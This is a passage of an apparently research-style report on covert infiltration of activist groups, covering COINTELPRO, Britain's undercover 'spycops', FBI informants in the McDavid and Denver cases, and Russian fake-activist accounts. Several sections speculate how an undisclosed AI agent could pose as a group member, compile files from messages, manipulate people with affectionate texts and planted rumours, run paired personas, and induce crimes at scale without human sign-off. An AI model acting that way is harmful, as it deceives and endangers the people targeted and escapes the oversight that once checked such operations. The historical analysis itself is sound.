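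In 1975 a journalist asked the FBI for documents about its actions against white hate groups. The FBI mistakenly included a January 1965 report that a senior Communist named Albertson had lost his place in the party through the FBI's "counter-intelligence efforts". In 1989 the government paid his widow $170,000 to settle her claim.

### Assaults that field offices counted as results

Field offices reported at least four assaults to headquarters as "results". Three were in San Diego, where agents were stirring up a feud between the Panthers and US, a rival Black nationalist organisation led by Ron Karenga. In one, US members broke into a Panther meeting and roughed up a woman. In another, US members attacked someone selling the Panthers' newspaper after the office had sent Karenga a hostile article from it. In the third, police raided the Panthers' headquarters on an FBI tip about "sex orgies",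 and other Panthers severely beat the woman who had let the officers in. In New Haven, an informant took sides in an argument to make it worse, then left when people began to hit each other.

US members had already killed two Panthers in Los Angeles in January 1969, according to *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party*, a companion report by the committee's staff. By late March the two groups in San Diego were talking, and the local Panther leader had promised not to hold a grudge. The day the field office learned of this promise, it asked for permission to post three more cartoons that mocked the Panthers and appeared to come from US. The truce broke down, and US members eventually killed four Panthers in the course of the feud. The staff could not directly link any particular FBI action to any particular act of violence, but they established that senior officials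 wanted violent clashes and approved tactics meant to cause them.

The FBI's claims of success call for some caution. Each office had to report results about every ninety days, and headquarters told offices to resolve any doubt about cause and effect in their own favour. Agents who reported a good result often received a commendation or a cash award. The San Diego office credited its cartoons with the attack on the Panther meeting on 4 April 1969. But headquarters' reply to the request for the new cartoons is dated the same day, so those cartoons can hardly have caused the attack, although the office had also posted one in early March.

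Even with these incentives, the offices reported results for only 527 actions, or 22 per cent of those approved. The other 78 per cent may also have done harm, because agents would hear of a fist fight from an informant but might never learn that a volunteer had quietly stopped coming to meetings.

### The FBI's defence

Every FBI witness told the Church Committee that the programmes were meant to prevent violence. The argument was that if fewer people joined a violent organisation, there would be less violence, so agents tried to discourage recruitment and break up existing groups. James Adams, a senior intelligence official, pointed out that headquarters had turned down some proposals because somebody could get hurt.

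The argument is most persuasive for the Klan. Its members had murdered civil rights workers, local police often would not act, and the FBI mostly kept to the groups it had named at the start. Moore considered the Klan programme one of the FBI's most effective, largely because the bureau had so many informants in the Klan. He was much less sure about the Panthers. He said nobody could count the lives saved when someone left an organisation or came to distrust its leader.

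But the FBI conceded that the Socialist Workers Party had never engaged in organised violence. When the committee's staff asked the woman from St. Louis whether ACTION had thrown bricks or burned buildings, she was shocked and said she was a pacifist. The San Diego cartoons are even harder to defend as a way to prevent violence, because the agents who posted them knew that two armed groups were trying to make peace. The committee concluded that much of the programme made sense only as an attempt to protect the existing social and political order.

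### The burglary at Media

On 8 March 1971 burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took documents that soon reached the press. Some were headed "COINTELPRO", a word nobody outside the FBI knew. Seven weeks later the FBI formally ended the programmes for "security reasons", though the committee found three later actions of the same kind. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, asked what COINTELPRO meant and sued for more documents. He obtained some in late 1973, and the Justice Department and then Congress began to investigate.

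The targets' suspicions had not exposed the programme in fifteen years, though some of them had guessed correctly. Albertson named the FBI within a day, and Shelton knew that something was wrong with his letter. But each had seen only one action and could look like a guilty or embarrassed man making excuses. Other people had no reason to suspect anything, since a letter from a jealous comrade or an angry neighbour was believable. In 1976 the Justice Department set up a committee to find people who still did not know that the FBI had harmed them.

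### Trust attacks that need only text

Some of these actions required people to be physically present, such as the informant at the San Diego meeting or the agents who opened a parked car in the middle of the night. But the anonymous letters, rumours, newsletters from an imaginary committee and most of what made up Lester Johnson were only words. A language model can produce such text cheaply and write a different version for every reader. FBI agents did this by hand, sometimes copying the supposed author's spelling and handwriting. Members of an online group have no handwriting or postmark to examine, and they may be used to dealing with people they have never met.

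A model would still need details about the people it wrote about. The St. Louis letter relied on two informants who had heard about a husband's doubts, and the remark about the draft counsellor required knowing where he had been before two arrests. Each of the FBI's programmes depended on a large effort to collect such information. An undisclosed AI participant could gather much of it, including who resents whom and who knew about a plan that went wrong, by reading the group's messages.

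An AI agent could also work without the FBI's slow approval procedure. Headquarters left 877 proposals unapproved, and it refused at least one because it thought a man might die. Someone who tells an AI agent to weaken a group may never read the messages it sends, so there may be nobody to refuse a dangerous one.

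## British undercover officers who lived as activists, 1968–2010

London's Metropolitan Police sent officers to live as activists for years at a time. Its Special Demonstration Squad (SDS) operated from 1968 to 2008, and a second unit, the National Public Order Intelligence Unit (NPOIU), did similar work from about 1999 to 2010. Together they sent about 140 officers into more than 1,000 groups, most of them left-wing.

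The best evidence about the early years is the first interim report of the Undercover Policing Inquiry (2023), which covers 1968 to 1982. The former judge Sir John Mitting leads the public inquiry. Few of the police's own records survive, but MI5 received the squad's reports and kept most of them from November 1974 onwards. Mitting could therefore compare what officers remembered with what they had written at the time.

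### A squad for one demonstration

In March 1968, demonstrators against the Vietnam War clashed with police near the American embassy in London, and 117 officers were hurt. The organisers planned a bigger march for October. In July, Detective Chief Inspector Conrad Dixon set up the squad to find out what they intended by sending officers to planning meetings, posing as supporters. He had no more than sixteen people in the field. They had no training or invented life histories, and their disguise was mostly scruffier clothes and longer hair.

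Several people wanted the Home Secretary to ban the march. He refused, partly because he knew from Dixon's weekly reports what the organisers were likely to do. Infiltration may have helped to protect this demonstration, since ministers have more reason to fear a march they know nothing about. But the squad carried on after October and soon had a second purpose, which was to gather information about individuals and their groups.

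### Dead children's names

By early 1974 new officers routinely searched the public registers for a child who had died and took the child's name. Anyone who checked would find a genuine birth record, and no living adult would claim the name. None of the surviving managers could tell Mitting who had started this or why. They assumed the families would never find out. "Michael James" (the inquiry refers to most officers by their cover names) visited the city where the child's parents had lived to make sure they had moved away. Some relatives did find out, including Kaden Blake, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, an alliance of people the police spied on. An officer had taken the identity of Blake's dead brother, Matthew Rayner, and called himself "Matt Rayner".

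Officers also acquired a flat, a job (or at least a story about one) and often a van. Few activists had vans, so an officer who had one was immediately useful. "Paul Gray" became the newspaper organiser of his branch of the Socialist Workers Party (SWP), a Trotskyist group, because he could collect the papers from the printers.

The officers joined gradually. "Vince Miller" bought the Socialist Workers Party's newspaper, started going to meetings and became a member. "Barry Loader" spent over a year in Maoist study groups before a small Maoist party let him in. The Workers Revolutionary Party, which was strict about security, came to trust "Peter Collins" so much that it sent him to spy on the far right.

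### What the officers reported

Officers volunteered for dull jobs, and many became branch treasurers, which gave them the membership lists and bank details. "Phil Cooper" became treasurer of the Socialist Workers Party's Right to Work campaign, where he controlled the bank account and had a desk at party headquarters. He passed on the leadership's weekly bulletins and, once the party had a computer, printouts listing its organisers and newspaper subscribers.

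Most of the officers' reports had little to do with disorder. The Undercover Policing Inquiry recovered about 2,600 reports from April 1975 to May 1978. About 1,400 were about individuals, including their views, jobs, relationships and families. The other 1,200 were about groups and their meetings, and only 200 of those covered plans for events that might have affected public order. The true share of reports about such plans was probably a little higher, because most of the surviving copies are MI5's and some reports on demonstrations went only to the police.

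Some of the 200 were useful. In August 1977 the far-right National Front marched through Lewisham, in south London, and the SWP planned to stop it. Officers reported where the party would gather and how it meant to attack the march. Miller, whom the party had made a steward, saw people leaving piles of half-bricks along the route. Mitting concluded that these reports helped the uniformed police prepare, though they already expected serious trouble. But the squad gave no warning of the Brixton riots in 1981, because none of the groups it had infiltrated started them.

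Managers told Mitting that standard practice was to report comprehensively on people and let the recipients decide what was useful. Police clerks opened a file on anyone whose name came up more than a few times. An AI agent that stores every message it reads would build similar files, even if its operator only wanted to know about the next demonstration.

### How much the officers steered

Trevor Butler, one of the squad's managers, said officers could become treasurers or membership secretaries but were not to take jobs that involved "direction setting and incitement", a rule that several of them broke.

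In late 1974 the officer Richard Clark, living as "Rick Gibson", wrote to the Troops Out Movement, which wanted British soldiers to leave Northern Ireland, and offered to help in south-east London. The movement had no branch there, so he and a student, Richard Chessum, founded one. Clark became the branch's secretary and later the movement's London organiser. Chessum told the inquiry that Clark understood little of the politics but was willing, enthusiastic and not attached to any faction. The police had helped to create a branch that they then spied on, although Chessum was already politically active and might have founded one without Clark.

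The officer known as "Colin Clark" helped organise the Right to Work marches of 1980 and 1981. Lindsey German, a leading SWP member, worked with him for three weeks on the second march and remembered that they both did their best to prevent arrests. Mitting accepted her account. Like Mary Jo Cook among the antiwar veterans, Clark apparently calmed a protest.

Barry Loader's case was more serious. He took part in clashes with the National Front, and prosecutors twice charged him under his false name alongside genuine activists. In the second prosecution, the police told a court official only that he was a valuable informant. Mitting found that this misled the court, and offered to ask a panel on miscarriages of justice to consider the convictions of the other defendants he could trace.

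Mitting found that most of the steering officers did from 1968 to 1982 consisted of keeping small organisations running. Many officers did very little of even this. "Graham Coates" spent about two years among anarchists and described one of their collectives as "an organisation of wishful thinkers".

An operator could give an AI agent Butler's rule, but the agent would probably have trouble keeping to it, because even routine jobs can influence a group. A treasurer advises on whether the group can afford a coach to a demonstration, and whoever drafts the agenda affects what members discuss. Some of the squad's officers ended up taking leading roles even though they met their managers at a safe house twice a week.

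### Sexual relationships

Male officers deceived women into sexual relationships throughout the squad's history. Vince Miller admitted to what he called a one-night stand with an activist whom the inquiry calls "Madeleine". She said the relationship lasted up to two months, and Mitting believed her. Her manager's diary from the time supported her account.

Chessum suspected that a woman who was sleeping with Richard Clark had voted for him against her own political inclinations. Mitting found this unproven, and found no evidence that officers in this period regularly used sex to gain acceptance. An internal police report from about 2014 or 2015 was more critical of the squad as a whole. In it, the police acknowledged that officers had relationships both to strengthen their cover and "for their own gratification", according to The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry*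 (2026). The police then knew of 24 allegations against 19 officers, and the inquiry has since identified seven more officers. Campaigners say that the police deceived at least 60 women.

The deception could also change the officer. "Jim Pickford" told a colleague that he had fallen in love with a member of his target group and wanted to tell her who he was. His managers withdrew him, and she later became his third wife.

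### Bob Lambert's leaflet and the Debenhams fires

Bob Lambert lived as "Bob Robinson" in the 1980s and joined London Greenpeace, a small group unconnected to the international organisation. In 1986 the group began handing out a leaflet attacking McDonald's. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance says Lambert co-wrote the leaflet, and has published a photograph of him distributing it in Oxford Street. Lambert acknowledged in a 2013 television interview that he had contributed to the text, but it is unclear how much of it he wrote.

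The leaflet, which a police officer had helped to write, expressed what the group already believed. McDonald's sued two activists, Helen Steel and Dave Morris, for libel over it, and the "McLibel" case became the longest trial in English history. John Dines, another SDS officer, lived with Steel during a two-year relationship that overlapped with the start of the lawsuit.

A much more serious allegation is that Lambert took part in an arson campaign. In July 1987 members of the Animal Liberation Front planted incendiary devices in three Debenhams department stores because the chain sold fur. The fires caused almost £9 million of damage in Luton, £350,000 in Harrow and £205,000 in Romford, according to the Romford Recorder's *Spy cops inquiry officer planned Debenhams bomb attacks*. Geoff Sheppard, who was convicted over the fires, told the inquiry that Lambert chose the Harrow store and later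 said he had planted the device there himself. Sheppard had chosen Romford, but had doubts when he found that the store sold no fur. He said Lambert persuaded him it was still a legitimate target.

If Sheppard's account is true, Lambert was an agent provocateur, since he talked a hesitant man into a crime and committed one himself. Lambert denies it. The Romford Recorder's *Bob Lambert denies planning Romford and Harrow bomb attacks* reports that six people have implicated him, and that in December 2024 he suggested witnesses might be accusing him falsely as "revenge" for his deception.

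Foot (2024), in *The 'spy cop' and the fur coat bomb*, adds that Lambert's intelligence led to two arrests. That fits either version, because an officer would have reported the others whether or not he had encouraged them. No court has convicted anyone of planting the Harrow device, so a third person could have planted it, but that doesn't show it was Lambert. Six witnesses are hard to dismiss as one person's grudge, but they come from the same circle, have good reason to hate him, and are recalling conversations from decades ago. Mitting's findings on the squad's later years are due in 2027.

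### Mark Kennedy and the Ratcliffe power station

Mark Kennedy worked for the NPOIU and lived among environmental activists as "Mark Stone" from 2003. He had a vehicle and more money than most of his friends, and they came to rely on him for transport. In April 2009 police arrested 114 people at a school in Nottingham. Some of them had planned to occupy the nearby Ratcliffe-on-Soar power station shortly afterwards. Activists later said that Kennedy had helped scout the site and agreed to hire and drive a truck.

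Prosecutors charged 26 people with conspiracy, and a jury convicted 20 of them in December 2010. The other six said they had not yet decided whether to join in, and their trial collapsed in January 2011 after their lawyers asked for information about Kennedy. He had secretly recorded the briefing at the school, and the recordings supported their account. In July 2011 the Court of Appeal quashed the 20 convictions because prosecutors had not disclosed this material to the defence. The judges thought it appeared to show Kennedy as an enthusiastic supporter of the plan and "arguably" an agent provocateur.

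Kennedy denied inciting anyone and said his superiors had always known what he was doing. The court used the word "arguably" and made no finding on the point. It overturned the convictions because the prosecution had withheld material, so it did not have to decide whether Kennedy had entrapped anybody or whether the plan would have gone ahead without him. He clearly gave the plan practical help, much as Robert Hardy did for the Camden burglars.

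Kennedy's recordings could help the defendants only once they knew an officer had been present. Similarly, an undisclosed AI agent's logs might show exactly who first suggested a crime, but the group's members would have to know the agent existed before they could ask its operator for the logs.

### How partners and friends exposed them

Activists worked out how to expose an SDS officer as early as 1976. Richard Clark, who used the cover name Rick Gibson, had applied to join the socialist group Big Flame, and its members looked into his background. They found Rick Gibson's birth certificate and then his death certificate. Clark had told a colleague that he had given two women different accounts of his past, which may have prompted the search. When the activists confronted him in a pub, he claimed to be on the run from the police. Two of his managers were watching from outside and ended his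 deployment immediately.

The squad's annual report praised Big Flame's "practical ingenuity" but did not mention the women. Officers kept using dead children's identities for years afterwards, although their managers knew that the child's birth and death certificates were enough to expose an officer.

Helen Steel made a similar search alone. John Dines, whom she knew as John Barker, had told her that both his parents were dead. He disappeared in 1992. When she tried to trace him, she found that the real John Barker had died as a boy. She eventually found a marriage certificate for Dines that gave his occupation as police officer.

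On holiday in 2010, Kennedy's partner of six years, "Lisa", found a passport in his real name. Her friends searched public records, learned that he was a policeman, and confronted him that October.

Many officers described a past with no relatives anyone could meet. Vince Miller told a sad, mostly invented personal history that discouraged people from asking questions. But plenty of genuine activists have lost their parents or fallen out with their families, so a missing family is only a reason to look further. Documents settled the matter in all three cases because the officer had either borrowed a real person's name or kept his own papers, but an AI persona may have done neither.

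These searches also depended on someone caring enough to make them. Women whose partners had disappeared had a reason to keep looking that ordinary branch members lacked.

Even a public inquiry with legal powers has relied on information from the public. "Dave Evans", who spied on London Animal Action and the SWP until 2005, denied any sexual relationships to a police investigation in 2013 and to the inquiry in 2022. In 2024, a member of the public saw Steel give evidence and came forward with information about a woman known as "Olivia". In July 2026, Evans admitted to a relationship with her, The Justice Gap reports.

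### Three justified targets

Mitting held that a police force could justify long-term infiltration of a political group only if the purpose was to prevent or investigate serious crime, such as terrorism, or if the group was a real threat to the safety of the state. He found that only three of the groups the squad penetrated between 1968 and 1982 met either condition. One was Provisional Sinn Fein, the political wing of the IRA. He named the other two only in a secret version of his report.

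Garden Court Chambers' *The end did not justify the means*, a summary by barristers in the inquiry, compares these three with "more than 1,000 groups infiltrated". This exaggerates the contrast a little, because that figure is usually given for the period to 2010, while Mitting's finding stops in 1982. But he was clear that the great majority of the early deployments failed both tests.

Mitting accepted that the squad had made a real contribution to policing demonstrations, and that most officers were conscientious and believed they were acting lawfully. He objected to its methods. Officers had to befriend people under false pretences, enter their homes, take posts in their organisations and use dead children's names, and neither senior police nor the Home Office seems to have asked whether better crowd control justified these intrusions. A police working party reviewed the squad in 1976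 and found "every justification" for it, but considered only how useful it was. Mitting thought the squad would have been closed rapidly if the public had known about its methods.

### The inquiry in late 2026

The inquiry heard its last open evidence on the SDS in September 2026. Closed hearings about fully anonymous officers were due that autumn, with closing statements in February 2027 and an interim report later that year, according to *Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026) by Hodge Jones & Allen, solicitors for more than a hundred participants. Some evidence no longer exists because the police destroyed files on antiwar campaigners, unions and individuals before the inquiry began, as they admitted in June 2026 (Morning Star, *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry*).

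The inquiry has not yet examined the NPOIU, and it may never. Mitting will retire in 2027, and on 16 July 2026 the Home Office opened a consultation on what should happen after that, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026). It offered three alternatives to finishing the work as planned: a narrower inquiry, a review without legal powers, or voluntary disclosure by the police to the people they had deceived. The Camden New Journal's *Campaigners fear ‘spy cops’ inquiry may be shut down* reports that the Home Office called his retirement an "opportune moment" to ask whether the inquiry was still the best way to achieve its aims. The inquiry was meant to take three years but has taken eleven and cost about £145 million.

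Campaigners blame the police for much of the delay. In Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026), Lisa points out that Lord Hanson, the minister in charge of the consultation, was policing minister in 2009, while Kennedy was deceiving her. The campaign analysed 2,690 letters to the Home Office and found that all opposed cutting the inquiry short. It had urged its supporters to write, so the letters aren't a sample of public opinion.

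Kennedy had not given evidence when the consultation opened. Neither had three other officers whom Police Spies Out of Lives' *Statement on Home Office consultation on future of #Spycops Inquiry* describes as central to some of the most serious allegations. The Home Office promised a response in the autumn, but no decision was publicly known by early December.

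## Paid informants and the escalation of tactics in the United States

Entrapment is a complete defence to a federal charge in the United States, so juries there sometimes have to decide whether an informant entrapped a defendant. The English judges who overturned the Ratcliffe convictions did not have to decide whether Mark Kennedy had entrapped anyone. Two FBI informants, "Anna" in California and Mickey Windecker in Denver, pushed activists towards crimes, and the entrapment defence did not help the person convicted in either case.

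### "Anna" and Eric McDavid

Anna was 17 when she infiltrated protest meetings in Miami in 2003 for a college assignment. A classmate who worked in law enforcement passed on her report, and the FBI recruited Anna to go undercover at other protests. In August 2004 she met Eric McDavid, a 26-year-old anarchist, at a gathering in Iowa and flirted with him. The FBI apparently became interested in McDavid in February 2005, when it arrested one of his friends for planting five incendiary devices near Sacramento, according to The Intercept's *An FBI Informant Seduced Eric McDavid Into a Bomb Plot* (2015).

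That June, Anna wrote to McDavid, "I think you and I could be great", and he told her she was never far from his thoughts. She later told the FBI that he planned to make small bombs from C4, a military explosive, and had invited two younger activists, Lauren Weiner and Zachary Jenson, to join him. Nobody recorded the conversation about C4, and McDavid denies it. He then went home to California and dropped out of contact.

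The FBI restarted the plot by inventing a sick aunt for Anna to visit on the West Coast. She bought Weiner a plane ticket with FBI money, and in November 2005 the four met at McDavid's parents' house. Anna pressed the others for a plan, but they talked only vaguely about targets. When McDavid asked where he stood with her, she said she didn't know how she felt. FBI behavioural specialists had read his messages and advised her not to reject him outright. They suggested telling him, "We need to put the mission first. There's time for romance later."

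In January 2006 the FBI rented a car and a cabin in the woods and hid recording equipment in both. Anna drove Weiner and Jenson across the country to collect McDavid. She brought a bomb recipe that FBI technicians had designed to fail, and took the group to look at a dam and a forest genetics institute. They bought ingredients and McDavid began mixing them, but the bowl cracked. The others kept putting off decisions. "I would like to one day stick to a plan," Anna complained. When she told her handler that she couldn't go on, he decided to arrest the group the next day. She testified that the FBI had paid her about $65,000 for her undercover work.

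Weiner and Jenson testified against McDavid in return for lighter sentences. In 2007 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, and he received 235 months in prison, almost twenty years.

### Inducement and predisposition

The entrapment defence depends on whether government agents induced the defendant to commit the crime and whether the defendant was predisposed to commit it before they made contact. *5.2 Entrapment*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defines inducement as government conduct that creates a substantial risk that an otherwise innocent person will commit an offence. This can include threats, promises of reward and appeals to friendship. Merely giving an opportunity to someone who was already predisposed to commit the crime is not entrapment.

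A defendant needs only slight evidence to put the entrapment defence before a jury, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. They can do this by proving either that agents did not induce the crime or that the defendant was already predisposed to commit it. If they prove predisposition, the defence fails however hard the agents pushed.

When jurors judge whether a defendant was predisposed to commit a crime, they can consider whether the defendant was reluctant, the defendant's character and reputation, who first suggested the crime, whether the motive was profit, and what kind of inducement the government used. They may also infer what the defendant was like before contact with an informant from what the defendant did afterwards, when the informant was already trying to persuade them.

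In *United States v. McDavid* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges applied these factors and upheld the conviction. Relatives and friends had described McDavid as gentle, but the judges gave more weight to evidence that he had become radicalised and thought nonviolent protest ineffective. They considered his anarchist beliefs arguably a stronger sign of predisposition than a profit motive would have been. Witnesses had said he proposed the bombing, and he had shown no reluctance. The judges also rejected the argument that he lacked the means to carry it out, because they thought the group could have managed without Anna, with more time or more careful spending. A test like this puts activists at a disadvantage because prosecutors can use their political opinions as evidence of character.

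The trial judge told jurors to assess McDavid's predisposition as of June 2005, when he and Anna first discussed bombing. She had known him for ten months by then, so jurors could count any influence she had already had on him as his own predisposition. When the jurors asked whether Anna had been a government agent in August 2004, the judge answered "yes" aloud but "no" in the typed copy. The appeal judges called any error harmless because they thought the evidence from August 2004 onwards also showed that McDavid was predisposed.

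### The withheld letters

At the trial a prosecutor dismissed romance as "a bit of a red herring", and Anna agreed that McDavid's love letters no longer existed. In 2014 new prosecutors found 13 letters between Anna and McDavid in their predecessors' file, according to Dean Kuipers Online's *Tough Questions for Feds after They Jailed an Innocent Man*. The defence had never seen the letters or about 2,500 pages of other material, including a request for Anna to take a lie-detector test, which her handler had blocked. In January 2015 McDavid pleaded guilty to a lesser conspiracy charge and left prison after almost nine years. The maximum sentence for the lesser charge was five years, KSL's *Convicted 'eco-terrorist' freed amid evidence dispute* reports.

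Prosecutors said the rules had required them to disclose only 11 of the documents, and that they had probably left those out by mistake. The judge agreed that the omission was inadvertent. No court has found that Anna entrapped McDavid.

The letters are mainly evidence of inducement, which would not have led jurors to acquit McDavid if they still thought he was predisposed. The lie-detector request may matter more, because the claim that he proposed the bombing relied heavily on Anna's word. Jenson supported her at the trial by calling McDavid the likely "brains" of the group. But in a recording made days before the arrests, Jenson had told Anna that McDavid was "not our leader", and Jenson later swore that the government had bullied him into backing its account.

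### Mickey Windecker in Denver

Windecker attended racial justice protests in Denver after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. He stood out as a white man in his forties who drove a silver hearse full of guns and boasted of fighting Islamic State alongside Kurdish forces. He then told the police that a Black activist, Zebb Hall, had talked of burning the city down. The FBI hired Windecker at the end of July and paid him more than $20,000 that summer.

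Some activists distrusted Windecker at first. In The Intercept's *How the FBI Infiltrated Racial Justice Protests in 2020* (2023), Trevor Aaronson explains that Windecker befriended a few naive members of a young socialists' group, and other people accepted him because he was always with them. The young socialists had in effect vouched for a man they barely knew. By August protesters were calling him "Drill Sergeant".

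Trey Quinn, who led some of the protests, tested Windecker by asking hypothetically about burning down a neighbourhood. Windecker said he knew the right man for the job, and the FBI recorded the question in its file as a real plot. Windecker then told other activists that Quinn was an informant, a tactic known as snitch-jacketing, and they stopped speaking to Quinn. This left a gap in the leadership that Windecker helped to fill.

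Azria Arroyo told The Daily Beast that when people at an August demonstration were uneasy about breaking windows, Windecker asked whether Black lives mattered to them. He and two companions then began damaging government buildings, she said. Four other activists similarly described him raising tensions. More than a dozen activists told Aaronson, whose investigation Transcend reposted, that Windecker helped organise and promote the protests of 22 to 29 August, when more than 70 police officers suffered injuries. Aaronson doesn't blame him for all the violence. The police had already used a lot of force, and many protesters were furious before Windecker had any influence.

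Windecker also had orders to draw particular people into a crime. He took Hall and another activist, Bryce Shelby, to lunch, told them "You need to have an objective", and said that a biker friend could supply weapons. Hall refused to join a violent plot. The biker friend, an undercover FBI agent called "Red", drove Shelby to the home of Colorado's attorney general and suggested that a hired killer might cost as little as $500. Shelby reportedly talked about pulling the trigger himself, but cut off contact. A detective later testified that the FBI had reached an "impasse", according to Metacast's *America Didn't Send Its Best*. Prosecutors never charged Shelby, though a judge had his guns taken away.

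Prosecutors did charge Hall. He had asked Windecker for military-style training, and Windecker wanted a gun in return. Windecker was a convicted felon and could not legally buy one, so he gave Hall $1,500 to buy it. Hall, who says he was terrified of Windecker, pleaded guilty to giving a firearm to a felon and got three years' probation. He later argued that his lawyer should have looked harder at an entrapment defence, but in *United States v. Hall* (2024) the Tenth Circuit refused him permission to appeal. The judges decided only that the lawyer had investigated adequately, and no jury has considered whether Windecker entrapped him.

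The FBI declined to comment, and Windecker denied ever working for it. The Justice Department first responded publicly in a 2023 court filing, described in The Intercept's *Lawsuit Targets FBI Probe of Racial Justice Activists* (2023). The department acknowledged that the investigation began with reports of what activists had said, but argued that the "violent nature" of their statements made them legitimate subjects. It called Hall's claims "meritless".

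The FBI is still recruiting informants among activists. Frances and Chilcote (2026) report in *FBI Raided Texas Activist’s House* that the FBI raided a Texas activist's house in 2026 and then offered her $200,000 to become an informant. That is about ten times what it is known to have paid Windecker.

### Were the targets willing?

FBI agents have told Aaronson that they play the accomplice in these plots so that a real criminal can't. On this view, someone who accepts a bomb recipe from an informant would have accepted it from anyone. The Colorado cases give this argument some support because they show that people can refuse. Hall and Shelby backed out of the assassination plot, and an activist in Colorado Springs walked away when an undercover officer tried to involve him in buying illegal guns. McDavid, by contrast, mixed what he believed were bomb ingredients on a hotplate. The FBI also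 had reason to worry about his circle, since his friend had planted real incendiary devices.

Informants have also stopped violence that they had no part in planning. Windecker did so years before he came to Denver, in a case unrelated to protest. According to FBI files, while he was in prison for threatening a woman with a gun, another prisoner tried to hire him to commit a murder that had already been decided on. Windecker instead became a witness and helped convict the people responsible.

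Accepting an informant's offer is weaker evidence of what a person would have done alone. McDavid had known Anna for seventeen months and hoped for a relationship with her. Hall bought a gun for a man who frightened him. Aaronson doubts that many real criminals are ready to do what the FBI did in these cases, and thinks most of the cases would not exist without it. At least one judge has taken a similar view. When she freed three men convicted over a fictitious plot against planes and synagogues, she wrote that "the real lead conspirator was the United States", as Hill reported for the Associated Press.

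### Material help and persuasion

Informants can give people the means to act, or they can persuade them to want to act or to stop hesitating. Entrapment law is mostly about persuasion. The judges in McDavid's appeal gave little weight to the car, cabin and money that the informant Anna provided, because they thought he already wanted to use a bomb.

But material help can decide whether anything happens, as Robert Hardy's lessons did for the Camden burglars. McDavid's group might never have met again if the FBI had not paid for travel. Yet the group had a cabin, a recipe and ingredients and still wouldn't settle on a plan, even though Anna set deadlines and showed her impatience. In Denver, an offer of weapons didn't get anyone to carry out an assassination.

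An offer of help can persuade a group to pursue a risky idea, because it makes the idea look practical and puts pressure on the group not to disappoint a keen volunteer. *Secret ICE Agent Tried to “Entice” Minneapolis Activists Into Confrontational Tactics* (Sledge, 2026) describes government documents about an undercover immigration agent who joined activists from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. The agent volunteered to build tools for "direct-action" protests. That term can cover anything from a blockade to sabotage, so the offer was not necessarily an invitation to violence.

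### Has a paid infiltrator ever urged nonviolence?

Chase (2017), an activist and educator, wrote that he knew of no documented case of a paid government or corporate infiltrator encouraging strategic civil resistance and nonviolent discipline. He argued that infiltrators have no interest in doing so, because violence drives away supporters and gives governments an excuse for repression. Chase (2021) repeated the claim when introducing a handbook on provocateurs.

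The cases of Mary Jo Cook and the British officer "Colin Clark" come close to refuting Chase's claim, because both tried to calm the protesters they had joined. Chase could reply that keeping a march orderly is not the same as urging civil resistance, which often means breaking a law openly and accepting arrest. His claim may be true if read that narrowly, but then we can't use it to judge whether infiltrators ever restrain people.

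Infiltrators who cause no trouble are also less likely to be exposed. Anna testified at a trial, and Windecker's role became public because a source gave Aaronson FBI files in December 2021, according to Voice Media Group. Cook and Clark are known because official inquiries examined infiltration in general, including by people who had caused no scandal. So the lack of known cases of infiltrators urging nonviolence is weak evidence that there are none.

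Infiltrators' interests also vary more than Chase allows. Police responsible for a march usually want it to stay peaceful, whereas an informant in a sting needs somebody to commit a crime. Chase's practical advice doesn't depend on his claim about their interests, though, because a group with firm nonviolent discipline gives any provocateur fewer opportunities.

### What an AI agent could supply

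An AI agent could use text to do much of the persuading that Anna did. It could send affectionate messages, remember what the other person had confided and adjust its replies, as FBI specialists helped Anna to do. It could set deadlines, complain when people missed them and spread a rumour like the one about Quinn. One operator could run two personas like Windecker and "Red", each confirming the other's story. Companies already sell AI personas to American police.

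An AI agent with access to money could buy a plane ticket, book a cabin or send somebody $1,500. It could also write technical instructions, though developers train models to refuse requests for bomb recipes. It would need a person to collect the car or hand over a gun, but it might pay a member to do this. It could not break the first window at a demonstration or frighten Hall with a hearse full of weapons. It also couldn't share a cabin with McDavid, and he might have lost interest in a correspondent he never met. Members of a group that meets only online would have less reason to find that odd.

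Anna and Windecker each focused on a few people. An operator could make the same offer to thousands of activists and pursue only those who responded. A jury would see anyone who accepted quickly as predisposed to commit the crime, even though the operator might have searched a very large group to find someone that angry or lonely.

Many of these targets could not plead entrapment, because the defence applies only to inducement by the government's agents. The Ninth Circuit's *5.5 Entrapment Defense* lists factors for jurors to consider: the relationship between the government and the person who encouraged the crime, the instructions that person received, and what officials knew and permitted. If a private company or a foreign state ran the AI agent without American officials' involvement, anyone it talked into a crime would have no entrapment defence, however hard the agent had pushed.

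## Fake activists online, from Russian staff in 2016 to AI agents in 2026

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid people to pose online as American activists. In 2016 its staff brought real Americans onto the street without sending anyone to join them. Ten years later, governments and private firms gave similar work to AI agents. In both periods it has been much easier to count the messages than to tell whether they changed what anyone thought or did.

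### Russian employees with American names

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with close ties to the Kremlin, funded the agency and said in 2023 that he had founded it. CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, calls the agency the archetype of this kind of covert influence work. A federal indictment of February 2018, which no trial has tested, describes how the agency operated. The Senate Intelligence Committee obtained the agency's posts from the social media companies and published a report in 2019.

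According to the indictment, more than eighty employees were working on the project aimed at Americans by July 2016. They worked in shifts that matched American time zones and circulated lists of American holidays so that their accounts would post at suitable times. They also wrote privately to real activists. One member of a Texas grassroots group advised them to focus on "purple states", where neither party was sure of winning, and they began using the phrase in their planning.

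The employees needed Americans for any physical task. Before a march for Donald Trump in New York in June 2016, they used the persona "Matt Skiber" to offer someone money for posters and a megaphone. For rallies in Florida that August, the agency paid one person to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. Fifty years earlier, an FBI office had used an invented person, "Lester Johnson", to support an anti-communist group in Detroit in much the same way.

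### Two rallies in Houston

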